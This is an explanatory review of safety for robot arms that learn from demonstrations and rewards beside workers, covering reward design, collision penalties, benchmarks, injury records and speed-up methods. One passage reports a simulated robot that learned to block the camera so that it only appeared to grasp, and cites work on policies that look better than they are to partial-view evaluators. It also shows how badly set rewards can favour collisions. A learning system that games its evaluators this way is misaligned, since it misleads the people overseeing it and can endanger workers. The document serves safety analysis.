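# Safety of robots that learn from demonstrations and rewards in workspaces shared with people

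## Robots that learn tasks beside people

Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. To teach a robot through demonstrations and rewards, a person shows it what to do, often by moving its arm by hand, and the robot then practises and keeps the changes that earn a higher score. This suits factories where the work changes often, because a worker who cannot program can still teach the next task. It also exposes the person beside the robot to motions that nobody specified in advance.

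The traditional protection against a moving robot is a fenced cell, which keeps people out while the arm runs. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the operator of a cell only has to show that the isolation works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* how many installations replace the solid fence with a light curtain, a row of beams around the robot's workspace that stops the arm when someone crosses it. A shared workspace is one that a person and a moving robot can both occupy during the task. A robot that hands parts to a worker needs one because it cannot do its job from behind a barrier.

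In safety engineering, a hazard is something that could injure someone, such as a robot arm swinging at head height or a gripper coming down on a table edge. Harm is the injury itself, and risk combines how likely that injury is with how severe it would be. A robot arm moving at full speed in a locked cell is still a hazard, but it poses almost no risk because nobody is inside. In a shared workspace, people are within the robot's reach, so protection has to come from limits on its motion and its contact with them, which safety standards express as distances, speeds and forces.

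### Learning from demonstration

Learning from demonstration means deriving a robot's behaviour from examples of a task performed by a person or another robot. A teacher can guide the arm by hand, steer it remotely (teleoperation) or do the job in front of a camera. The recordings contain states and usually actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as joint angles, speeds, camera images and the position of the workpiece. An action is what the robot does next, such as a motor command or a new target position for the gripper. Learning produces a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action.

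Eder and colleagues distinguish three forms of the method. The most basic is copying actions, in which the learner adjusts its policy until its action in each recorded state is as close as possible to the teacher's. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a dissertation on training real robot arms, Padalkar (2026) writes that this approach is simple and needs little computation, but that its main weakness is that small errors accumulate. A gripper that drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path reaches a state for which it has no example, so its next action is a little worse and the drift grows.

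A robot can instead learn a model, which predicts the state that will follow an action, and a reward function, which scores how desirable the result is. It can then compute a policy that scores well, even from starting positions that no one demonstrated. Inferring the reward from examples is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it assumes that the teacher acted well by some unstated standard. Padalkar warns that incomplete demonstrations can leave the inferred reward biased or under-specified. This matters for safety because, if nobody stood near the arm during teaching, the recordings contain no evidence of how to move near a person.

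In the remaining form, the robot plans from the effects of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that hold after it. For example, "grasp" requires an open gripper around a part and ends with the part in the gripper, and "place" requires a part in the gripper and ends with the part on the bench. The robot learns these conditions from the demonstrations, and a planner then chains actions until the effect of the last one matches the goal.

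A robot that successfully learns a task from a person may still move differently from that person. Eder and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it. Imitation alone was not enough, and the robot succeeded only once it had learned the objective of the task. Its hand then moved quite differently from the human hand because its grip and hand structure were different.

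### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is the number that measures how well the learner is doing. At each step the robot observes the state, the policy selects an action, the action changes the state, and the robot receives a reward. The learner then adjusts the policy π to raise the expected total

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

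Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many runs, which differ because of noise in the sensors and motors. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a reward two seconds away is 100 steps ahead and counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one. A γ close to 1 therefore favours policies that give up some reward now for more later.

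To learn this way, a robot must explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. A common technique is to add random noise to the policy's output. Padalkar notes that this unstructured noise makes an arm move abruptly and erratically, and that learning a complex task from scratch can take thousands of attempts.

That drawback is a major reason to combine the two methods. Demonstrations give the robot a policy that roughly does the job, and rewards then improve it. Padalkar tried this on a small bayonet-style cable connector, which the arm had to push into its socket and twist until it locked. A trajectory learned from demonstrations alone failed because it did not account for contact forces or small errors in the arm's geometry. The robot then explored around the demonstrated path, deviating more where the demonstrations had varied more. It learned the task in 45 attempts on average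 and reduced the contact force as it learned. A connector held in a known place is far more predictable than a bench where a person is working, but demonstrations and rewards play the same roles in both.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a formula. A program can calculate the reward from the distance between a part and its target, or from whether the arm has struck something, without a person watching.

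Some qualities are hard to express as a formula, so a person provides the reward by marking an attempt as a success or a failure, or by saying which of two attempts was better. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that current methods assume the people who give such signals understand the dangers. They add that researchers often neglect the possibility that people give a wrong safety signal.

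Developers can train a model on demonstrations or past human judgements to predict the reward for attempts that no person has scored. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, lists robot systems that already use learned rewards in the early stages of training. Such a model takes little effort to query, but it learns only from its training examples, so its scores are least reliable in situations unlike them.

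### How developers train current robots

Much current research centres on the vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works published up to October 2026. Developers typically start with a network trained on web images and text, train it further on robot data, sometimes 10,000 or 20,000 hours of it, and then adapt it to a particular robot with demonstrations of the target task. The review describes adapting the model with demonstrations as the default, and says reinforcement learning on deployed robots has only recently become practical at scale.

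In the best-documented case, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then on demonstrations of one task at a time, such as folding laundry, making espresso or assembling boxes. A pair of robot arms then attempted the task on its own, and an expert could take over remotely to correct a mistake. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and a formula converted the labels into rewards of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one.

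Rewards like these give little information about which of several thousand actions made the difference. The team therefore trained a second network, a value function, to predict how many steps remained until success. An action received a positive mark if the prospects after it were sufficiently better than the value function had predicted, and a negative mark otherwise. Corrections by experts always received a positive mark, which is reasonable only if the experts correct well. The team then retrained the policy on all the data, including the marks, and ran it with the mark set to positive. The result depended on human judgement, a formula and a learned model, although the learned model here estimated future reward and did not issue the reward itself.

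Amin and colleagues' method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, making espresso and handling mixed laundry. They also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and assemble boxes that a factory used for packaging. They measured only success rate and completions per hour, so the results are strong evidence that rewards improve a demonstrated skill, but they don't show whether a person standing near the arms would be safe.

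Three papers from 2026 vary this approach. *RL Token* adds reinforcement learning during operation to a model of the same family, whose policy outputs fifty actions at a time, enough for one second of motion. *Z-1* improves a policy through the robot's own attempts, without further private demonstrations, and *ROVE* extends this kind of training to humanoid robots with dexterous hands. The approach is still far from universal. Of the 22 leading models that Kadam and Parsa compared in detail, only seven had a distinctive method for this last phase of training, and some of those relied on demonstrations alone.

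### Two periods of exposure

A person can be within reach of a robot's arm both while the robot is learning a task and later when it performs the task, and the danger is different in each case.

Exploration makes the learning phase hazardous. Eder and colleagues stress that a reinforcement learner has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, because it uses penalties to tell them apart. According to Gu and colleagues, a robot that learns without a predictive model of the world cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Collisions with workers are unacceptable as training examples, so developers can keep people away during practice or move the practice into a simulator. People are then protected only while these arrangements last. Simulators also reproduce contact poorly, which Padalkar gives as a reason for training on the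 real arm.

Once the robot is performing the learned task, the random noise can be switched off, which makes its motion more regular. But the worker is exposed to the robot for much longer. An arm that fetches a part every 30 seconds makes 960 trips in an eight-hour shift, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips will occur about once every ten shifts. The worker also does things that training never covered, such as leaning across the bench or reaching back for a dropped screw.

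Gu and colleagues treat safe exploration and safe collaboration as separate stages, with exploration finished before collaboration begins. The two stages are harder to separate when robots are trained after deployment. In Amin and colleagues' procedure, the robot works, the developers use the results to retrain its policy, and the robot goes back to work, possibly several times. A worker beside such an arm may face a changed policy after each round, which supports Eder and colleagues' argument that part of the safety certification has to take place after installation.

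### The running example

For example, a robot arm might fetch parts for a worker at a bench. The worker teaches it by demonstration, and it carries each part from a bin to the bench at 1 m/s. The robot then improves through rewards for completed deliveries, and after some weeks it makes the same trip at 2 m/s. The worker's hands are often on the bench when the gripper arrives. The hazard is the moving arm, which could cause harm by bruising the worker's forearm or crushing a finger between the gripper and the bench.

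| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as taught | 1 m/s | Speed of the gripper after demonstration |
| Speed after learning from rewards | 2 m/s | Speed of the gripper on the same trip, later |
| Reflected mass | 4.26 kg | Mass a person would feel at the point of contact |
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | Delay between detecting a person and starting to brake |
| Braking deceleration | 2.33 m/s² | Speed lost per second once braking starts |

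The taught speed and stopping figures are based on a laboratory set-up, but the rise to 2 m/s is hypothetical. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) had a seven-jointed KUKA arm repeat a task at up to 1 m/s while a person occasionally reached into its workspace to replace an object. An arm that takes 0.43 s to stop from 1 m/s decelerates at 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.33 m/s².

The reflected mass is an assumed value for one posture and one direction of motion. It is much smaller than the mass of the machine. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a mass of about 20 kg for the moving parts of a KUKA arm of this type. On a real arm, the reflected mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Braking varies too, since in the controller that Svarny and colleagues built, the joint that takes longest to stop sets the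 stopping time for the whole arm. The example holds both values fixed so that only speed differs between the arm as taught and the arm after practice.

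## How task rewards lead to collisions

A robot arm rewarded for completed deliveries can hit a worker at the bench even when its sensors are accurate and its motors follow every command, because of how it learned. This can happen in four ways. The arm may try a harmful action while exploring, its reward may leave out the person, its reward may penalize collisions too lightly, or the arm may encounter a situation absent from its training. Developers have to tell these causes apart because a measure that prevents one often doesn't prevent the others.

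### Four routes to the worker's forearm

During practice, one random variation takes the gripper low over the bench while the worker's hand is there. A learner without a predictive model receives a collision penalty only after contact, so the penalty cannot prevent the first collision. Suppose each practice trip has a 1% chance of contact. Over 45 trips, the average number of attempts Padalkar's arm needed to learn its connector task, the chance of at least one contact is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. Researchers therefore put a simulated person in the workspace when they study learners whose actions nothing overrides, as Thumm and Althoff (2022) did.

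The reward can also omit the person. Suppose the formula gives a fixed number of points for each delivered part and subtracts 1 for every second the trip takes. If the gripper brushes the worker's sleeve and the part still arrives on time, the trip scores the same as one without contact. A harder blow that delays the part by 0.2 s lowers the score by 0.2, exactly as much as a 0.2 s delay at the bin. Training on this formula doesn't teach the robot to avoid the worker, and it moves the path closer to the worker if the shortest way to the bench lies there. Amin and colleagues' reward also has no term for people. It could account for harm to them only if the human labeller marked a harmful attempt as a failure.

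Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but they have to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, a path that sometimes hits a worker earns a higher average reward than a slower path that never does. A learning algorithm that works correctly will then favor the path with collisions, because the reward formula ranks it higher.

Finally, suppose the penalty is large enough, the developers have switched exploration off, and the arm practised only with a worker sitting upright at the bench. The arm keeps clear for weeks. Then the worker leans across the bench to reach a dropped screw, putting their head somewhere it never was during practice. The policy still produces an action, as a neural network does for any input, but it was never rewarded or penalised for how it acted in this situation. Gu and colleagues found little testing under conditions that differed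 from training in the research they reviewed. In one study, a robot learned to pack boxes with a person, but the researchers evaluated a single scenario with a heavily engineered reward and did not try the policy in the real world or with people from outside the training group. Some policies for handing over objects also worked poorly when the handover took place somewhere new.

After a collision, an engineer with good records could work out which route was responsible:

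| Route | What happens at the bench | How to recognise it | Effect of a larger collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A random variation sends the gripper into the worker's hand | The same policy keeps clear when it runs without added noise | None until a collision has happened |
| Person omitted | The arm takes the shortest path, past the worker's elbow | The contact changes the score only through lost time | None, because the formula has no penalty to enlarge |
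| Collision underpriced | The arm takes a quick path that occasionally hits the worker | The contact lowers the score, but the quick path still wins on average | Reverses the ranking once it is large enough |
| Unfamiliar situation | The worker leans across the bench and the arm keeps to its path | The training data contain nothing similar | None, unless practice covers the situation |

These routes to collision can overlap. A reward formula may include a heavy penalty for hitting a person, but if nobody stood at the bench during practice, the penalty never applied, and the resulting policy is the same as if the developers had left it out.

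### What a collision has to cost

The size of an adequate penalty follows from a short calculation. Let the reward subtract 1 for every second of a delivery. The direct path crosses the worker's side of the bench, takes T seconds and hits the worker with probability p. A detour avoids the worker and takes 3 seconds longer. If each collision costs P, the expected scores are

direct path: −T − pP

detour: −(T + 3)

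The detour scores higher only if the collision risk p times the penalty P is greater than 3, so the penalty must exceed 3 ÷ p. This threshold is 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 for a 2% risk and 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 for a 0.1% risk.

The required penalty therefore grows as the risk shrinks, so a penalty that once worked can become too small. Suppose a developer sets the penalty at 200 when the direct path has a 2% risk of collision. The expected penalty is then 4, which outweighs the 3 seconds saved, so training favours the detour. With more practice, the arm could take the direct path more precisely and reduce the risk to 0.1%. The expected penalty would then fall to 0.2, and training would favour the direct path. At 960 trips a shift, the arm would collide with the worker about once every shift.

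The calculation also assumes that the learner has an accurate estimate of p, which takes many practice trips to obtain. If the true risk is 0.1%, there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that 200 practice trips pass without a collision. The direct path then appears free of risk, so raising the penalty from 3,000 to 3 million makes no difference. If one collision occurs in the 200 trips, the apparent risk is 0.5%, five times the true figure. Developers can raise the penalty or replace it with a constraint, a limit the policy must meet regardless of reward, but both require evidence about collisions, which should not come from practice with people.

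A different mistake can make a collision score higher than finishing the task. Developers usually divide practice into attempts, called episodes, that end when the robot completes the task or something goes wrong. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score and a collision ends the episode with no further penalty. An arm that collides at step 5 then scores −5, while one that works carefully and finishes at step 40 scores −40. Unless finishing earns a large enough bonus, training for a higher score favours the early collision. Discounting with γ = 0.99 changes the scores to about −4.9 and −33.1, so the collision still scores higher.

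In this example, a collision penalty above 35 makes finishing the better option. If the task took 400 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 395, so a penalty that a developer copies from a short task can be too low for a long one. Amin and colleagues' penalty for failed attempts avoids this problem, as long as it outweighs the steps saved and the labellers count a collision as a failure. Protective equipment can create the same problem. If a light curtain stops the arm and the episode ends there without a penalty, the arm can raise its score by tripping the curtain early.

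### When people give the reward

Scores given by a person can cover what a reward formula leaves out, such as a gripper passing close to somebody's face, but they don't always mean what the learning algorithm assumes.

In 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards. The algorithm treated each reward as a judgement of what the robot had just done, but the trainers also used rewards to guide what it would do next, for instance by rewarding an object they wanted it to pick up. The robot learned better when the researchers added a separate channel for guidance. The same confusion could arise at a workbench if a worker presses "good" to encourage the arm as it turns towards the right bin, and the algorithm instead reinforces the fast swing past the worker's elbow that came just before.

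Later experiments found that feedback also depends on how well the robot already performs. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), cited by Gu and colleagues, showed that a trainer's feedback and the robot's policy influence each other, although many algorithms assume that feedback is independent of the current policy. A worker might praise a clumsy delivery in the first week and ignore an identical one in the fourth, when better deliveries have become normal. An algorithm that scores both responses on the same scale would treat the second delivery as worse than the first, even though they were identical.

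Another problem is that people can only reward what they see. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who see only part of what happens, and proves conditions under which training on their judgements produces policies that look better than they are, even without any intention to deceive. If the worker scores deliveries from a clip that shows the bin and the bench but not the space beside their own shoulder, a near miss and a clean delivery look alike.

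Gu and colleagues also point out that several people with different values may train the same robot, that someone may mislead it on purpose, and that the long-term effects of a behaviour are hard to predict, which makes it hard to score. They consider the human labour required prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. This is one reason to use a learned reward model, but such a model is likely to miss whatever its human examples missed.

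These errors can lead to collisions in the same ways as a badly written reward formula. The reward omits a near miss if the worker cannot see it, and penalizes it too lightly if the worker sees it but still gives the robot a good mark because the part arrived quickly.

### Success that hides unsafe motion

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 vision-language-action models completed their tasks by moving unsafely. They used two existing sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which an arm handles objects on a tabletop, and RoboCasa-365, which is set in kitchens. They left the tasks and the tests for success unchanged, recorded each run, and then checked the recording against eight kinds of limit.

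Three of the limits cap contact forces at 200 N, whether the arm or the object it holds presses on the furniture or two other things collide. A run also counts as unsafe if the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm, tilts what it carries by more than 15°, lets it slip by 2 cm, exceeds 87 N·m of torque in a joint or touches itself. A limit applies only where the task permits the robot to respect it, so the tilt limit does not apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. The team wrote the limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. This gives a margin as well as a verdict, so that 201 N and 500 N do not count as the same violation. For each broken limit, the severity is

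(measured value − limit) ÷ (severe value − limit), up to a maximum of 1.

If the severe value is 400 N, a contact of 300 N scores 0.5. Each run gets the score of its worst violation.

Eighteen policies each attempted 800 tabletop runs, and nine each attempted 900 kitchen runs. All fifteen tabletop policies with average success above 90% still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs were unsafe. Some of the results are as follows:

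| Tasks | Policy | Successful runs | Runs with no violation | Successful but unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Tabletop | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| Tabletop | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| Kitchen | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| Kitchen | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Among the kitchen policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but about the same share of its runs were free of violations, so it had nearly twice as many unsafe successes. Violation counts also don't measure severity. π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes of the kitchen policies but the highest average severity of the nine.

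Across 18,000 runs, 58% of the failures broke a safety limit, compared with 22% of the successes, so failure is still a warning sign. But 3,324 of the successful runs were also unsafe, and an evaluation based on success alone would have counted them as good.

Fan and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training reduces errors in the robot's actions or final positions but does not measure contact force or disturbed objects, and the tests for success often set no limits on these either. This is another example of the omission route, though here the object at risk is a salt shaker rather than the worker's forearm. Fan and colleagues go too far in writing that nothing in current training or evaluation penalises an unsafe path, because their own review of earlier work includes SafeVLA, a method that penalises safety violations during training.

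A further experiment supports the explanation. The team collected 1,600 runs from one policy, π₀.₅, and formed 607 pairs that began in the same state. Both runs in each pair succeeded but only one was safe, so a reward for success alone would have scored them the same. Training the policy to favour the safe run raised the share of runs without a violation from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

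The benchmark shows that task success, which many developers use as a reward, carries little information about safety once a policy is good at its task. It does not show that reinforcement learning makes robots less safe than demonstrations do. Sixteen of the eighteen tabletop policies learned from demonstrations. The two that used reinforcement learning stayed within the limits in 76.4% and 78.2% of runs, which is inside the range of the other sixteen.

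The absolute rates depend on where the limits are set. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, which may mean that the limit does not suit the task. The simulator is also imprecise about brief impacts, and most of the excessive forces on the tabletop lasted only a single control step. A small trial on a real arm found the same pattern, and 4 of its 26 successful runs were unsafe. But none of the scenes contained a person, and the 200 N limit is only a stand-in that the team borrowed from guidance on contact between robots and people, so the rate of unsafe runs in this benchmark is not an estimate of the rate of injuries.

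### The record of injuries

Government records describe many injuries caused by robots but contain little about what generated the robot's motion. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor, and most appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

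Non-fatal injuries are more common. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots were involved in 54 and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. They call for collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and feet, which the worker at the bench would need. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

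*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest set of cases, with 1,076 claims. About 85% of the claims involved medical care only or no more than a week off work, and 58% arose from contact with objects or equipment. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period, but the team lacked the employee counts needed to calculate a claim rate.

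The data do not show that arms working beside people cause most injuries, although reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as collaborative. That category covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and reviewers had to judge it from descriptions one to three sentences long. In 18.8% of all claims, the robot had no power at the time. Some of the injuries were strains from lifting robot parts.

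None of these studies traces an injury to a learned policy, but this is weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because the records could hardly show such a link. Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but had no category for whether its motion was programmed or learned. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, an article from the CDC, the US public health agency, acknowledges that robot injuries lack standard codes and that injury data systems lack details on how incidents happened. The American and Korean data also end between 2017 and 2022, before reinforcement learning on deployed robots became practical at scale.

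Recent accidents with humanoid robots may not fill the gap. In November 2025, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, classifies this as an AI incident and refers to the robot's autonomous or semi-autonomous behaviour. But according to Ziniu News, in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部* (2026), staff were controlling the robot, and the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The girl's mother said that the family had requested the operating logs and the investigation report but had received neither. The kick may have been a learned motion or a programmed one, but on the museum's account the immediate cause was an operator's error.

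A month later, another Unitree humanoid kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) lists press reports that give different causes. One describes a robot under remote control through motion capture and attributes the kick to a delay, while another attributes it to an error in measuring distance. Neither explanation involves a policy that increased its reward by endangering the engineer.

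*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙* (China Newsweek, 2026) describes two more cases from 2026. In Urumqi, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach. In Chengdu, one left its preset path, moved into the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator. Neither show had a physical barrier around the robot. The Chengdu case looks most like a failure of control, but it could have many causes besides a learned policy. To identify the cause, investigators would need to know which policy version was running, whether exploration was on, and what the training data and reward contained.

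## Why learned motion becomes faster

The arm in the running example doubles its speed after some weeks of learning from rewards. The doubling is hypothetical, but several research groups achieved similar gains on real robots in 2025 and 2026, mostly on purpose. Rewarding a robot only for finishing a task also tends to make it move faster, even if nobody asks for speed.

### Why demonstrations are slow

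People steer a robot more slowly than they move their own hands. In *SpeedTuning*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that an operator using ALOHA, a widely used system for steering two robot arms, needs over 15 seconds to cut tape and stick it to a box, and more than 22 seconds to put a velcro shoe on a foot. A person can do either by hand in under five seconds. Operators also go slowly to avoid mistakes because, as Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *VOLT*, the quality of a policy is limited by the quality of its demonstrations.

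In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured where operators slow down most. They compared recordings of people steering a robot arm remotely with recordings of people moving a handheld gripper. Within 2 to 4 cm of a grasp or release, the steered arm moved at 45% of its speed in open space, and the handheld gripper at 67% of its own.

A policy that imitates slow demonstrations also copies their pace. The slowness comes mostly from the controls, the operator's skill and the object in the gripper, so it protects a worker beside the arm only as a side effect. A method that removes unnecessary slowness can therefore remove that protection too.

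### How reward favours speed

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it finishes a task and nothing before then. If it makes f decisions a second and finishes after T seconds, the discounted reward is

γ^(f × T)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and five decisions a second, finishing after 10 seconds scores 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and finishing after 5 seconds scores 0.99²⁵, or 0.78. Halving the time therefore raises the score by 29%, although the reward has no term for speed.

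Discounting can also make a faster method score higher even if it fails more often. If a failed attempt scores 0, a 5-second method that succeeds 78% of the time scores the same on average as a 10-second method that always succeeds. Training will favour the faster method if its success rate is above 78%.

The incentive to move faster grows when the task repeats. If each delivery takes n steps and the robot keeps delivering, the total discounted reward is γⁿ ÷ (1 − γⁿ). This total is 1.53 for 10-second deliveries and 3.50 for 5-second ones, so halving the delivery time more than doubles it. More frequent decisions also strengthen the incentive. At fifty decisions a second, a single 5-second delivery earns about twelve times the discounted reward of a 10-second one, so a developer who raises the decision rate without adjusting γ puts far more weight on speed.

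*SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated arms with this kind of reward and γ = 0.99. In one task, an arm started from a policy that imitated ordinary demonstrations of lifting a block. After 3.6 million steps of reinforcement learning alone, it lifted the block twice as fast, with 99% success. Discounting was therefore enough to make the motion faster, though it took a lot of practice.

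Developers can also reward speed directly. Amin and colleagues' reward of −1 for every step makes each saved step worth the same amount. Yuan and colleagues instead pay a bonus at every step of

α × v^β

where v is the factor by which the robot speeds up its original motion, α sets how much the bonus counts and β sets how steeply it rises with speed. If an attempt ends at success, a robot running v times as fast needs about 1/v as many steps, so its total bonus grows with v^(β−1). With β = 1, the total is the same at every speed. With β = 2, the value the team chose, doubling the speed doubles the total. The team found that β = 2 gave the best combination of speed and success, while training was less stable at β = 0, where only discounting favours speed.

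A robot trained with rewards like these slows down only where moving fast would reduce its reward. Yuan and colleagues' robot learned to pour almonds slowly to avoid spilling them, but it opened the lid and picked up the can quickly. Similarly, an arm rewarded only for deliveries would slow down when placing a fragile part, but not when passing a worker's elbow.

### Resampling demonstrations

The simplest way to make a robot move faster than the demonstration is to delete part of the recording. A demonstration is a list of positions, and the robot moves to the next one at fixed intervals. At 20 positions a second, the bench arm moving at 1 m/s covers 5 cm per interval. If a developer trains on only every second position, the arm covers 10 cm in the same interval, so it moves at 2 m/s.

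Speeding up the whole recording spoils delicate movements, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose which parts to speed up. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) first trains a policy at normal speed and measures how much its possible actions vary at each moment. Wide variation suggests that precision matters little, so the method speeds up those parts more. The resulting policies ran up to three times as fast.

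Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues used a vision-language model to label the segments of each demonstration video "speed-up" or "maintain-speed". In one task, a Franka arm carried a tower of loose wooden blocks. A rival method accelerated the carrying motion because it was a simple straight line, and the tower fell. The vision-language model kept that motion slow. Across five tasks, the team's policies were on average 2.13 times as fast as policies trained on the original recordings. Deleting even more positions from the recordings lowered success by almost 30% in the two tasks where they tested it, and saved little time because the arm had to retry after mistakes.

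A label covers a whole segment, even if only part of it needs care. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) divides each demonstration into short windows, usually of 16 steps, and has a language model choose a speed-up factor of 1, 1.5 or 2 for each. The model receives a description of the scene, the recorded motion and a calculation of what each factor would remove from the training data. On a Franka arm, the method cut the average time for stacking cups from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, with one fewer success in 32 trials.

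Both models are instructed to base caution on the demands of the task. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues instruct their model to speed up "whenever possible", except during delicate interactions, and mention objects and obstacles but not people. Lee and colleagues instruct theirs to start from a speedup factor of 2 and slow down for alignment, placement or tight clearance. They add that a higher peak in the commanded speed is not by itself a reason to choose a lower factor. In one simulated window, doubling the pace raised that peak from 0.99 to 1.82 m/s. Under such instructions, a robot would naturally move fast through the open space between the bin and the bench, although a worker may reach through it.

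Faster motion also leaves the robot less able to react, as Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge. Their policy carries out 16 actions from each prediction at 20 actions a second, so it can act on one prediction for up to 0.8 seconds. In that time, the bench arm would travel 0.8 m at 1 m/s and 1.6 m at 2 m/s.

### Learning the tempo by trial

Developers can also let the robot learn its pace instead of fixing it before training. Yuan and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a second one to choose how fast to run the original's actions. They tested three simulated and three real tasks on ALOHA, including throwing away a tea bag and preparing a plate of food, and achieved speed-ups of more than 2.4 times. Pouring almonds took 200 steps instead of 500, or 4 seconds instead of 10 at the robot's 50 steps a second.

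Nam and colleagues change the policy itself. They first speed up pieces of the demonstrations by random factors (up to three in simulation) so that the policy learns many tempos. Reinforcement learning then favours the tempos that finish the task soonest without failing. With this method, the simulated arm doubled its block-lifting speed after 0.7 million steps of practice instead of 3.6 million, and with 1,400 failed attempts instead of 5,500.

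Nam and colleagues also trained a real five-jointed arm to pick up small wooden blocks and drop them in a box. After 16 minutes of practice, it placed 20.76 blocks a minute instead of 11.4, without needing more resets per success. It carried blocks quickly and approached them carefully. But the policy tries many tempos at the start of practice, which they warn may raise safety concerns.

One of their simpler tests shows how speed can outweigh a collision. In a simulated maze, hitting a wall bounced the robot back and slowed it down but did not end the attempt. A policy that started from demonstrations that had been sped up uniformly took corners too fast and kept bumping into the walls for much of its training. A wall is a poor substitute for a person, but the maze reward, like the delivery reward, counted contact only through the time it lost.

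### Borrowing a faster person's pace

A developer can also copy the pace of people who do the task faster. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) matches each phase of a robot demonstration to the same phase of a person doing the task by hand, and retimes the robot to the person's tempo. Moon and colleagues trained a model, the speed prior, to predict how fast people with a handheld gripper would move along each 2 cm of a path, so they do not need a matching recording. They used these predictions to retime each robot demonstration without changing its path, then trained a policy on the result.

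Their results are the best evidence that a faster robot doesn't have to move much more violently. They compared their policy on 120 simulated tasks with one that simply played all its motions faster. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and lower jerk means smoother motion.

| Policy | Average speed-up | Success | Peak gripper speed | Jerk (10³ m²/s⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1.00 | 46.2% | 0.30 m/s | 0.31 |
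| Uniform acceleration | 2.48 | 53.0% | 0.69 m/s | 2.41 |
| Learned speed prior | 2.38 | 60.8% | 0.52 m/s | 1.16 |

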